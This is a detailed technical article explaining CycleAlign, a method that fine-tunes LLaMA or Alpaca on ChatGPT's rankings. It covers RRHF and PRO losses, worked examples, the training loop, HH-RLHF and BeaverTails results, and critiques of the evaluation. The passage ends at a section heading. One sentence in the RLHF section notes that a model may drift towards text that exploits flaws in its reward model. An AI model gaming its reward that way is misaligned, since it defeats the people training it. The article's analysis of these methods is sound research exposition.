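# CycleAlign: aligning an open language model with rankings from a closed one

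## The problem CycleAlign addresses and the ranking methods it builds on

CycleAlign fine-tunes a small open language model to give more helpful and less harmful answers. A closed model, ChatGPT, ranks several of the open model's answers to the same prompt, and the open model trains on that ranking. The open model also ranks the answers itself, and CycleAlign adds the part of the ranking on which both models agree to ChatGPT's prompt as a worked example for the next ranking. Hong, Tu and colleagues (2024), at Renmin University of China and Alibaba, published the method as *CycleAlign* in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, after posting a first version in October 2023.

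Hong and colleagues call ChatGPT the black-box model because they can use it only through an API and cannot see or change its weights. The white-box model is the one they train, which is either LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, or Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions.

### Human preference data and HH-RLHF

A model that has only learned to predict web text will continue a prompt with whatever plausibly comes next, including abuse or criminal advice. One remedy is to train it to copy ideal answers, but these are slow to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Preference data consist of such comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one.

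CycleAlign takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 labelled dialogues from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose one of two replies to continue with. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more *harmful* reply, so the better answer in those pairs is the one they rejected.

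The dataset has four subsets, which differ in the kind of request and in the model that wrote the replies. The counts come from Hong and colleagues.

| Subset | Where the replies came from | Training pairs | Test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| harmless-base | An early assistant model, under red-teaming | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| helpful-base | The same early model, given ordinary requests | 43,835 | 2,354 |
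| helpful-rejection | The early model again, with a preference model picking from a batch of samples, usually 16 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| helpful-online | Models already trained on human feedback, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,007 | 1,137 |

Only one of the four subsets, harmless-base, is about harm, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on only one kind of data, it did much worse than chance on the other. A fine-tuning method can therefore improve on the three helpfulness subsets while getting worse on harmless-base, and a pooled score will hide the loss.

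The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Bai and colleagues did not expect the workers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the complaints about it

The standard way to use such data in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model to follow instructions. They then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r for the answer's quality. The training objective is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a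 reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. PPO limits how far a single update can move the model. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, since otherwise it may drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model.

PPO needs a lot of memory. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, count four models that must be loaded together: the model in training, a frozen reference copy for the penalty, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a better answer from an average one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four. Some set-ups need fewer because they add the value estimate to another model as a small extra output. PPO was also unreliable. It has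 many settings to tune, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study devoted to getting it to work, described stable RLHF training as still a puzzle.

The other complaint was that human labels are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of comparing two summaries at about $0.67 for a human and $0.06 for a language model, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller. The gap has since widened. Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 2026 prices of $1 or more for a human label and less than a cent for an AI one.

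The complaint about PPO has held up less well. Group relative policy optimization, a later algorithm, removes the need for a value model by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to prevail over simpler substitutes despite the extra engineering. CycleAlign dates from a time when many researchers hoped to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

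### Training on a ranking directly

Ranking methods train the language model on an ordered list of answers, without reinforcement learning, using much the same setup as ordinary fine-tuning. CycleAlign can use either of two such methods, RRHF or PRO, as its training objective.

Both start from the same quantity, a score p that the model itself gives to an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and the tokens before it. The score is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x,

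p = (1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Since probabilities are below one, their logarithms are negative, and so is p. A value nearer zero means that the model gives the answer's tokens higher probability on average. A plain sum would fall with every added token, which would put long answers at a disadvantage whatever their content. Sorting the answers by p gives the model's own ranking without a separate scorer, and CycleAlign's feedback loop depends on this ranking.

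Yuan and colleagues designed the RRHF loss to penalise every pair of answers that the model has in the wrong order:

L(RRHF) = Σ max(0, p of the worse answer − p of the better answer), summed over all pairs.

A pair in the right order adds nothing to the loss, however small the gap between the two. Yuan and colleagues found that the loss worked without a required margin, so they had one less setting to tune.

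PRO comes from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, who objected that cutting a ranking into pairs throws away its overall shape. Their loss contrasts the best answer with all the others, then removes it and contrasts the next best with those that remain, and so on down the list. With n answers numbered from best to worst,

L(PRO) = − Σₖ log [ exp(pₖ) / (exp(pₖ) + exp(pₖ₊₁) + … + exp(pₙ)) ], for k from 1 to n − 1.

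The fraction is exp(p) for answer k divided by the sum of exp(p) over answer k and all answers ranked below it. For two answers, the formula is the reward model's Bradley–Terry objective, with the language model's p replacing r.

Hong and colleagues misprint both loss formulas, so anyone rerunning CycleAlign is better off taking them from the original RRHF and PRO papers. In the CycleAlign paper's version, the RRHF loss has an extra minus sign in front, which would reward the model for ranking responses in the wrong order, and the PRO loss is missing the logarithm.

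### An example with three answers

Suppose the white-box model has written answers A, B and C, with p of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, and a judge ranks them A, B, C from best to worst. Ranking them by the model's p, from highest to lowest, gives B, A, C.

Under RRHF, only the pair A–B is in the wrong order, and it contributes −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3. The pairs A–C and B–C contribute zero, so the loss is 0.3.

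For PRO, exp(p) is about 0.30 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.22 for C. A's share of their sum is 0.32, and the negative logarithm of that share is 1.13. B's share of the total for B and C is 0.65, which has a negative logarithm of 0.44. Adding the two negative logarithms gives a loss of 1.57.

The two losses also push the model in different directions. The table gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, with its sign reversed, so a positive number means training raises p.

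| Answer | Judge's rank | p | Push from RRHF | Push from PRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1.2 | +1 | +0.68 |
| B | 2 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.08 |
| C | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.59 |

RRHF raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. PRO also raises A's score, but it mainly lowers C's, which was already last. B's score hardly changes because the comparison with A lowers it while the comparison with C raises it. RRHF stops adjusting the scores once A and B are equal, but PRO never fully stops. If A and B swapped scores, so that the model's order matched the judge's, the RRHF loss would be zero. The PRO loss would still be 1.38, and it would approach zero only as the gaps between the answers' scores grew without limit.

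Neither loss measures how good the answers are in absolute terms. A model could satisfy RRHF here by making B less probable, without improving anything. Both methods therefore add an imitation loss, which trains the model to reproduce the best answer word by word. Yuan and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight, after finding that a weight of 10 or 100 on the ranking loss made results worse. Song and colleagues multiply the imitation loss by a factor that grows with the length of the ranking and is 0.2 for three answers.

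PRO ignores how much worse a lower-ranked answer is, so it treats a near-tie the same as a large difference in quality. Song and colleagues offer a correction that scales each contrast by the gap in reward-model scores. CycleAlign has the same weakness but cannot use this correction, because ChatGPT gives it only a ranking, without scores.

### What ranking methods leave unsolved

RRHF needs one or two models in memory instead of four. It needs no value model because it compares the answers with one another. Yuan and colleagues also drop the reference copy, arguing that RRHF normally collects all its answers before training begins, so the model is not being trained for reward on new text that it keeps generating. That argument does not apply to CycleAlign, which samples new answers from the model throughout training and, like RRHF, has no penalty for drifting from the starting point. Sampling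 during training also takes longer. On eight A100 graphics processors, training with RRHF took Yuan and colleagues four to six hours when they sampled the answers in advance and about 30 hours when they sampled them during training.

The cost of labels remains, because the answers still have to be ranked. The RRHF experiments ranked them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and Song and colleagues also used a reward model to rank the extra answers they added to HH-RLHF. An obvious alternative is AI feedback, which by 2023 was already used in reinforcement learning under the name RLAIF. CycleAlign combines the two ideas by replacing PPO with a ranking loss and the human judge with ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so CycleAlign still depends indirectly on human labels, but the people running it don't have to pay for new ones.

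That combination alone would be one-way distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs or judgments but nothing from the student changes the teacher's prompt. Hong and colleagues hold that the teacher's ability, in this case its ranking ability, limits such training. (The 2023 version uses the vaguer phrase "inherent bottlenecks".) They argue that ChatGPT easily makes mistakes when its prompt contains only a fixed, hand-written demonstration, and that such a demonstration cannot adapt as the white-box model's behavior changes during training.

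A ranking mistake by ChatGPT can affect how the model is trained. If ChatGPT had wrongly ranked B above A among the three answers, its order would have matched the model's own. The RRHF loss would then be zero and would not correct the error, while PRO would make B even more probable.

A student may still do better than its teacher ranks, because random mistakes partly cancel over many prompts and the student can learn the underlying pattern from a judge who is right more often than not. Consistent mistakes do not cancel, and we should expect these from an AI judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. It is therefore plausible that the teacher's ranking ability limits the student, but this depends on what kind of errors ChatGPT makes, and Hong and colleagues assert the limit in their motivation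 without measuring it there.

Hong and colleagues also assume that a weaker model's rankings can improve a stronger model's. In the 2024 version, they cite work by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The parallel is loose, because Burns and colleagues trained the stronger model on the weaker model's labels, whereas CycleAlign changes only the examples in ChatGPT's prompt. The method could also go wrong early in training, when the white-box model ranks responses poorly and any agreement between the two models may rest on a shared error. If Hong and colleagues are right, ChatGPT should rank more accurately with the shared rankings in its prompt than without them, and the white-box model should end up better as a result.

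## How the training cycle works, step by step

CycleAlign works through 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, one at a time. Each prompt is one step, which has up to five iterations. In each iteration, the white-box model writes new answers, both models rank them, and training updates the white-box model's weights once.

1. Take the next prompt, which is a conversation ending in a user's message. Reset the list of demonstrations to the single static one.
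2. Sample three answers from the white-box model.
3. Send ChatGPT the prompt, the three answers and the current demonstrations. ChatGPT returns a ranking of the answers and a better answer of its own.
4. Compute the white-box model's score p for each answer and sort the answers by p.
5. Update the white-box model on ChatGPT's ranking, using the ranking loss plus the imitation loss.
6. If the two rankings are identical, or if this was the fifth iteration, go to the next prompt.
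7. Otherwise, add the agreement ranking to the demonstrations and return to 2.

The reset in 1 means that the list of demonstrations starts again from the static example for each prompt, and only the white-box model's weights carry over to the next. The 2024 version makes this clear. In the 2023 version, Hong and colleagues write that they update the demonstrations continuously during training, which sounds like a list that grows over all 1,000 prompts.

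Every dynamic demonstration therefore concerns the same prompt that ChatGPT is judging. By the third iteration, ChatGPT may be given two earlier sets of answers to that prompt, each with its ranking. These examples are highly relevant, but ChatGPT starts each new prompt with no more help than it had on the first.

### The ranking prompt and the static demonstration

The ranking prompt is a fixed template that starts with an instruction to order the answers from best to worst by harmlessness and helpfulness. Harmless content is ethical and respectful, does no harm, and protects the user's privacy and information security. Helpfulness is how useful an answer is for the user's query or concern. The demonstrations come next, followed by the new prompt and its answers, numbered from 0. ChatGPT has to reply in JSON, with the ranking in a field called "desired_rank" and its own "more harmless and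 helpful" answer in a field called "response".

The static demonstration uses the question of how to make a lot of money in a short time. Hong and colleagues collected four answers of varying quality, some from ChatGPT and some from a person.

| Number | Answer, in brief | Desired place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Rob a bank, commit telecommunication fraud or sell drugs | 4 |
| 1 | Start a small business or freelance with skills you already have | 1 |
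| 2 | Drink a lot of wine and cry loudly in the street at midnight, so that people give you money | 3 |
| 3 | Visit the future in a time machine, note the winning lottery numbers, and come back to buy a ticket | 2 |

The demonstration gives this order as [1, 3, 2, 0], which lists the answer numbers from best to worst. Code that misread the list as the ranks of answers 0 to 3, in that order, would put the time machine first and the bank robbery second.

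The definitions contain no rule for weighing harmlessness against helpfulness, although the two often conflict in HH-RLHF. The static demonstration covers only easy cases. Its top answer is both useful and harmless, and the useless time-machine answer ranks above the two that Hong and colleagues class as harmful. The demonstration never ranks a polite refusal against a useful but slightly risky reply, so ChatGPT has to rank such replies by its own standards.

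Hong and colleagues also don't say whether they shuffle the answers in ChatGPT's ranking prompt, although they do shuffle them when they use GPT-4 to evaluate finished models. Language models used as judges often favour an answer because of its position in the list. Shuffling matters most in the dynamic demonstrations. If the code inserts the agreed answers in ranked order, the desired ranking will always be [0, 1], and ChatGPT could learn from the examples to return answers in the order it received them.

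### Extracting the agreement ranking

When the two rankings differ, Hong and colleagues keep the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of answers that appear in the same order in both rankings, even if other answers come between them. If several are equally long, the method keeps the one whose answers ChatGPT ranks highest.

In the example with answers A, B and C, ChatGPT's order is A, B, C and the white-box model's is B, A, C. The two rankings put A and B in opposite orders, so no common subsequence contains both. The longest common subsequences are "A, C" and "B, C". ChatGPT ranks A above B, so "A above C" becomes the new demonstration.

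With three answers there are only six cases. The table lists them for a ChatGPT order of A, B, C.

| White-box order | Longest common subsequences | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | The step ends |
| A, C, B | A, B and A, C | Add "A above B" |
| B, A, C | A, C and B, C | Add "A above C" |
| B, C, A | B, C | Add "B above C" |
| C, A, B | A, B | Add "A above B" |
| C, B, A | Single answers only | Not specified |

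The two models share no ranked pair only when their rankings are exact reverses. Hong and colleagues do not explain what happens then. Adding a single answer would give ChatGPT no information about ranking, so the sensible choice is to add nothing and sample again.

The agreement ranking is always a part of ChatGPT's ranking. The white-box model can remove pairs from that ranking but can never reverse one. This filtering helps only if the pairs that remain are correct more often than the pairs it removes.

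Hong and colleagues expect this partly because they assume that ChatGPT usually ranks better than the white-box model, which is why ChatGPT's order breaks ties. They also expect the white-box model's rankings to become more accurate as training brings it closer to human preferences, which would make its agreement with ChatGPT more informative. They prefer demonstrations with highly ranked answers because the white-box model's answers keep improving, so good answers are more like the ones ChatGPT will have to rank next. They add that better answers are harder to tell apart, so ChatGPT will need the demonstrations to help rank them.

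Suppose, hypothetically, that ChatGPT orders a pair correctly 70% of the time and the white-box model 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree on the right order with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and on the wrong order with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. About 78% of the agreed pairs are then correct, compared with 70% for ChatGPT alone. If the white-box model is right only half the time, the filter adds nothing. If it is right 40% of the time, only 61% of the agreed pairs are correct, so the demonstrations are worse than ChatGPT's unfiltered rankings.

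The weak point is that the two models' rankings don't stay independent. Each update pushes the white-box model's scores towards ChatGPT's order, and the next iteration uses the same prompt, so some of the later agreement will come from what the white-box model has just learned from ChatGPT. This also affects the stopping rule, since identical rankings can mean that the white-box model has learned to rank well or that it has learned ChatGPT's errors.

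### The update and the weight on imitation

The total loss is

L = L(rank) + λ · L(imitation),

where L(rank) is either the RRHF or the PRO loss. The imitation loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the answer to be copied, which is simply −p for that answer. Hong and colleagues set λ to (l − 1)², where l is the number of candidate answers. With three candidates, λ is 4.

If A is the answer to copy, its p of −1.2 gives an imitation loss of 1.2, or 4.8 after weighting. The total loss is 0.3 + 4.8 = 5.1 under RRHF and 1.57 + 4.8 = 6.37 under PRO.

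The push each loss gives A's score is a better measure of its effect on the weights than the size of the loss, because a large loss can have a small effect. The ranking loss pushes the score up by 1 under RRHF and by 0.68 under PRO, and the imitation loss adds 4 in both cases. Imitation therefore supplies 80% of the upward push under RRHF and about 85% under PRO.

CycleAlign's weight on imitation is 20 times the 0.2 that PRO uses for three answers, which comes from the formula 0.05 · (l − 1)². But the PRO paper does not say whether it averages or sums the imitation loss over tokens. If PRO averages, as CycleAlign does, CycleAlign puts far more weight on imitation. If PRO sums, the weight of 0.2 applies to every token, and PRO puts more weight on imitation than CycleAlign does for any answer longer than 20 tokens. Yuan and colleagues' formula for RRHF sums over tokens with a weight of 1, so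 CycleAlign gives imitation less weight than RRHF does for answers of more than four tokens.

CycleAlign's PRO version probably needs the imitation loss. Song and colleagues removed parts of PRO and scored the resulting models with a reward model on a scale from 0 to 100. With three answers per prompt, one of them from ChatGPT, full PRO scored 67.97. It scored 67.84 without the imitation loss and 68.40 without the correction for gaps in quality, but only 43.16 with both removed. Song and colleagues suggest that either one keeps training from penalizing answers that are almost as good as the best. CycleAlign doesn't measure gaps in quality, so only the imitation loss can do this.

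### Which answer does the model copy?

The published description is unclear about which response the white-box model learns to imitate. In the formula, it is the top-ranked candidate, so the model would copy the best of its own three answers. But according to the caption to the ranking prompt, ChatGPT writes another response "to supervise the white-box model". In the 2023 version, Hong and colleagues describe this as a better response for supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation).

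The overview figure shows the white-box model writing all three candidates, so it does not support reconciling the two by counting ChatGPT's answer as the best of the three and having the white-box model write the other two. That reading would also leave ChatGPT with only two answers to rank. Two rankings of two answers either match, which ends the step, or have no ordered pair in common, so no useful demonstration could arise unless the comparison also included ChatGPT's answer.

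More likely, the two models rank three answers by the white-box model, which then learns to copy a fourth by ChatGPT. In that case A receives only the push from the ranking loss, and the push of 4 goes to ChatGPT's answer. Most of the training signal would come from copying ChatGPT's text, which is the ordinary one-way distillation that Hong and colleagues set out to improve on. If the target is A instead, the white-box model trains on its own best answer and never sees a better one. These are quite different methods, so anyone rerunning CycleAlign would first need to know which one it uses, and could check the code the paper links to on GitHub.

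### Settings and cost

Hong and colleagues cleaned the HH-RLHF data with a procedure based on code from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, then sampled their 1,000 prompts across all four subsets. They stopped at 1,000 because the white-box model's performance had stabilized by then. Their training settings differ considerably from those in the original PRO and RRHF experiments.

| Setting | CycleAlign | PRO | RRHF |
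| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Prompts per update | 1 | 112 | 64 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 512 | 192 |
| Weight on the imitation loss | 4, averaged over tokens | 0.2 for three answers | 1, summed over tokens |

CycleAlign's learning rate is ten times PRO's, and each update uses a single prompt. One bad ranking can therefore change the weights more than it would in PRO, which averages each update over 112 prompts.

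A run takes about seven hours on one A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, or about 25 seconds per prompt. It changes all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, which commonly takes about 112 GB with Adam, the usual optimizer (16 bytes per parameter). Hong and colleagues use the DeepSpeed library and cite its ZeRO-Offload technique, which presumably made the training fit by moving much of this data to the computer's main memory.

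Each iteration requires one request to ChatGPT, so a run takes between 1,000 and 5,000 requests. Hong and colleagues plot an average of roughly two to four iterations per step, so the actual number is probably between 2,000 and 4,000.

Hong and colleagues name serial processing as the method's limitation. Their code handles one prompt at a time, and the graphics processor is idle for much of the run. The iterations within a step must run in order because each one needs the updated model and the latest demonstrations. But different prompts share only the white-box model's weights, so a new implementation could process many prompts together and average their updates. It would then make fewer updates and need a new learning rate. Hong and colleagues wrote that they were developing a parallel version.

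### Pitfalls for a new implementation

The misprints in the ranking losses are dangerous because the imitation loss can hide their effects. Suppose the RRHF loss keeps its stray minus sign and A is the answer to copy. The ranking loss pushes A's score down by 1, but the imitation loss pushes it up by 4, so A's score still rises and the training curves may look normal. Leaving out the logarithm in the PRO loss is even harder to notice, because the pushes keep their direction and only shrink. They shrink most when the model gives the better answer a very small share. In the example, the ranking push on A would be 0.22 instead of 0.68.

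Hong and colleagues also call p a probability, although their formula defines it as an average log-probability. This makes the ranking step ambiguous, because they say only that the white-box model ranks answers by "generation probabilities". New code should rank answers by p, which the loss also uses, rather than by the probability of the whole answer.

CycleAlign gives no sampling settings either. The settings have to produce some variety, because any ranking of three nearly identical answers is noise. Yuan and colleagues found too little variety in ordinary beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations. They got their best scores by random sampling at a temperature of 0.8, slightly below the model's natural level of randomness, so 0.8 is a reasonable starting point.

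The code also needs a rule for unusable replies. ChatGPT may return broken JSON, leave out an answer, or refuse a prompt. Refusals are a real possibility with the red-teaming conversations in harmless-base, and skipping every refused prompt would remove many of the prompts that teach harmlessness.

The experiment can no longer be rerun exactly because OpenAI has retired gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the version of ChatGPT that ranked the answers. Hong and colleagues say another black-box model can replace it. A stronger ranking model would probably make fewer mistakes for the demonstrations to correct, so the loop might help less than it did in 2023.

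### The human input that remains

CycleAlign takes only the prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations in HH-RLHF and never trains on the preference labels. People also wrote the ranking prompt with its definitions, contributed to the four answers about making money, and chose the order of those answers.

Much more human judgment comes in through ChatGPT's training. Some also comes through Alpaca-7B, because its instruction-following examples came from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The HH-RLHF labels also have an indirect influence, because Hong and colleagues chose the limit of five iterations that scored highest on their evaluation reward model, which was trained on data that included HH-RLHF.

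## Results on HH-RLHF and the comparison with RRHF and PRO

CycleAlign scores higher than RRHF and PRO on the HH-RLHF test dialogues, but its lead over PRO is only about one point out of 100. Hong and colleagues scored all the methods with a reward model, then had GPT-4 and human annotators compare CycleAlign's answers with PRO's.

The reward model is OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*. Its training data include a tenth of Anthropic's human preference data, OpenAssistant's own conversations, and several other sets, such as comparisons of summaries. Song and colleagues had already used this model to evaluate PRO. They passed its raw scores through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to keep a few extreme scores from dominating the average.

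### Total scores

| White-box model | Training | Total score | Gain from CycleAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | None | 40.67 | |
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 58.65 | |
| LLaMA-7B | RRHF | 63.12 | |
| LLaMA-7B | CycleAlign with the RRHF loss | 68.43 | +5.31 |
| LLaMA-7B | PRO | 67.40 | |
| LLaMA-7B | CycleAlign with the PRO loss | 68.41 | +1.01 |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 54.26 | |
| Alpaca-7B | PRO | 67.64 | |
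| Alpaca-7B | CycleAlign with the PRO loss | 68.97 | +1.33 |

Hong and colleagues describe their best model as roughly matching ChatGPT. That holds when ChatGPT is given a plain prompt and scores 70.43, but ChatGPT reached 73.13 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Two of the differences printed in the paper do not match its scores. CycleAlign's total gain on Alpaca is 1.33 points, not 1.27, and it trails PRO on harmless-base with LLaMA by 2.24 points, not 1.98.

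The total score is an average over all 8,552 test dialogues, of which only 27% belong to harmless-base. CycleAlign scores lower than PRO on that subset with both white-box models. Its lead in the total comes from the three helpfulness subsets, where it outscores PRO by an average of 2.2 points with LLaMA and 2.5 with Alpaca. If harmlessness counted for half of the total, the two methods would tie with LLaMA, and CycleAlign would lead by only about 0.3 points with Alpaca.

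The choice of ranking loss makes almost no difference in CycleAlign. The two LLaMA versions are 0.02 points apart, whereas PRO beat RRHF by nearly five points in Song and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason for the smaller gap is that the imitation loss supplies most of the upward push in CycleAlign with either ranking loss.

### The conflict over harmless-base

GPT-4 and the annotators compared answers from the two Alpaca models, one trained with PRO and the other with CycleAlign using the PRO loss. Their results are nearly the reverse of the reward model's. The last two columns give the percentages of comparisons that CycleAlign won, tied and lost.

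| Subset | CycleAlign's reward score minus PRO's | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| harmless-base | −1.81 | 70 / 1 / 29 | 69 / 9 / 22 |
| helpful-base | +3.33 | 48 / 4 / 48 | 49 / 17 / 34 |
| helpful-online | +0.93 | 46 / 12 / 42 | 44 / 15 / 41 |
| helpful-rejection | +2.41 | 51 / 6 / 43 | 44 / 15 / 41 |

On harmless-base, PRO scores higher than CycleAlign under the reward model (73.13 to 71.32), but CycleAlign wins by a wide margin in both the GPT-4 and human evaluations. CycleAlign's largest gain in reward is on helpful-base, where the GPT-4 evaluation shows no difference between the two methods.

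Hong and colleagues don't say how many comparisons they made. If they made 100 per subset, the result on harmless-base would be far too lopsided to be chance. On helpful-base, people preferred CycleAlign 49 to 34, but two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, and the other helpfulness results would be weaker evidence still. It is also unclear how the human evaluation produced ties, because the written instructions only let annotators choose the first answer or the second. Perhaps several people judged each pair and split evenly.

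Hong and colleagues attribute the conflict to the reward model's limitations and conclude that CycleAlign produces much less harmful content than PRO. The comparisons don't establish that CycleAlign is less harmful, because annotators were told to choose the better answer by both harmlessness and helpfulness. An answer can therefore win on harmless-base by being more helpful, even if it is no safer.

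In one of the two published examples, a user asks for the best way to launder or counterfeit money. PRO's model refuses in two sentences. CycleAlign's model warns about fines and prison, then suggests getting a job, starting a business, investing or opening a bank account. Neither answer is harmful, and many people would prefer the second because it offers more. In the other example, about a song by Santana, CycleAlign's answer is also longer. Both people and language models tend to favour longer answers, but Hong and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so readers cannot tell how much of the preference for CycleAlign's answers is due to length.

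An average score and a win rate can also rank models differently even when both are correct. If CycleAlign's answers were slightly better in 70% of cases and much worse in the rest, it would win most comparisons and still have the lower average. That would be a problem for harmlessness, where the rare, very bad answers matter most. The distribution of reward scores would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only averages.

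Each measure may also favour one of the methods. The annotators' definitions of harmlessness and helpfulness are word for word the ones in ChatGPT's ranking prompt, so people judged CycleAlign by the standard it was trained on. PRO was trained on rankings from an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. Song and colleagues deliberately used a smaller model for training than the one that produced the scores in the table, but both come from the same project and may share preferences. If they do, the reward scores understate CycleAlign's advantage over PRO.

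### How comparable the baselines are

The largest gain in the paper is 5.31 points over RRHF, but Hong and colleagues copied the RRHF and PPO scores from Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues had trained both methods on HH-RLHF with an extra answer from ChatGPT for each prompt. Both papers use the same reward model and include four models that neither team trained, but their scores don't match.

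| Model | Score in the PRO paper | Score in the CycleAlign paper | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 38.94 | 40.67 | +1.73 |
| Alpaca-7B | 52.72 | 54.26 | +1.54 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 61.27 | 63.85 | +2.58 |
| ChatGPT | 68.48 | 70.43 | +1.95 |

Different prompts, sampling settings or limits on answer length could cause such a shift. Song and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens, and the CycleAlign paper doesn't report a limit. If the RRHF model would have gained as much as these four, CycleAlign's lead over it would shrink to between 2.7 and 3.8 points.

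RRHF is also a weak baseline in this setting. Song and colleagues found that training LLaMA to copy the highest-scoring of the three answers gave 63.83, slightly more than RRHF's 63.12. CycleAlign's table omits this imitation baseline and direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO scored 64.10 in the PRO paper, almost four points below PRO, so including it would probably not have changed which method came first.

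The comparison with PRO is fairer because Hong and colleagues retrained PRO and scored it themselves. But their PRO model on LLaMA scored 67.40, down from 67.97 in the original paper, while all four untrained models scored higher than they had there. The retraining may have gone worse than the original, or the change in measurement may affect untrained models more than trained ones. If the original PRO model also gained 1.5 to 2.6 points under the newer set-up, it would score between 69.5 and 70.6, above CycleAlign's 68.41. Scoring the original model with that set-up would show which explanation is right.

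Hong and colleagues report no repeat runs either. With a test set this large, the choice of test dialogues adds little noise, but two training runs of the same method can produce different scores, particularly when each update uses a single prompt. That difference could be larger than a one-point lead.

The source of the training answers affects scores much more than any of these gaps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, adding one ChatGPT answer per prompt to the original pairs raised PRO's score from 55.35 to 67.97 and RRHF's from 52.25 to 63.12. Adding an Alpaca answer instead raised PRO's score only to 58.72.

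### How much data each method uses

CycleAlign's clearest advantage is that it needs few prompts. The PRO figures below are from the original experiments on HH-RLHF with ChatGPT's answers added.

| | PRO | CycleAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | about 160,800 | 1,000 |
| Answers ranked | 3 per prompt, collected beforehand | 3 new ones in each iteration |
| Source of the ranking | 1.4-billion-parameter reward model | ChatGPT |
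| Answers written by ChatGPT | about 160,800 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Updates to the weights | about 2,900 | 1,000 to 5,000 |

CycleAlign uses 0.6% of the prompts and a small fraction of the ChatGPT text. It does not use fewer updates than PRO, because PRO uses 112 prompts for each update.

The main comparison cannot show that CycleAlign learns more from each prompt, because PRO's score might also level off long before it has used all 160,800 dialogues. Hong and colleagues did not train PRO on a small sample to find out.

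### The test on BeaverTails

Hong and colleagues tested whether the results carry over to other data with 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset not used in training. They scored the answers with a different reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-reward. Its scores have no fixed range, and higher is better.

| White-box model and loss | Original method | CycleAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, RRHF | −6.86 | −3.26 |
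| Alpaca, PRO | −7.85 | −3.34 |
| LLaMA, RRHF | −9.36 | −3.30 |
| LLaMA, PRO | −4.56 | −1.85 |

CycleAlign wins all four comparisons by large margins. The smallest average gap is 2.71. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers that far apart about 94% of the time.

However, the scorer almost certainly measures only helpfulness. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* describes it as trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to help a model called Beaver become more helpful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) describes preference data with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, the training algorithm the scorer belongs to, measures harm with a second model, which Hong and colleagues did not use.

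Many BeaverTails prompts ask for something harmful. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice counts as more helpful than a refusal, even though it is far more harmful. A higher score on such prompts could come from better refusals or from more compliance. The test is good evidence that CycleAlign's answers seem more helpful on unfamiliar prompts, but not evidence that they are safer.

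The BeaverTails test required new answers from RRHF models based on both LLaMA and Alpaca, so Hong and colleagues must have had such models. Scoring them on HH-RLHF would have given a direct comparison with RRHF, but the paper reports only the copied score in its main table.

### RRHF's own experiments with ChatGPT and repeated sampling

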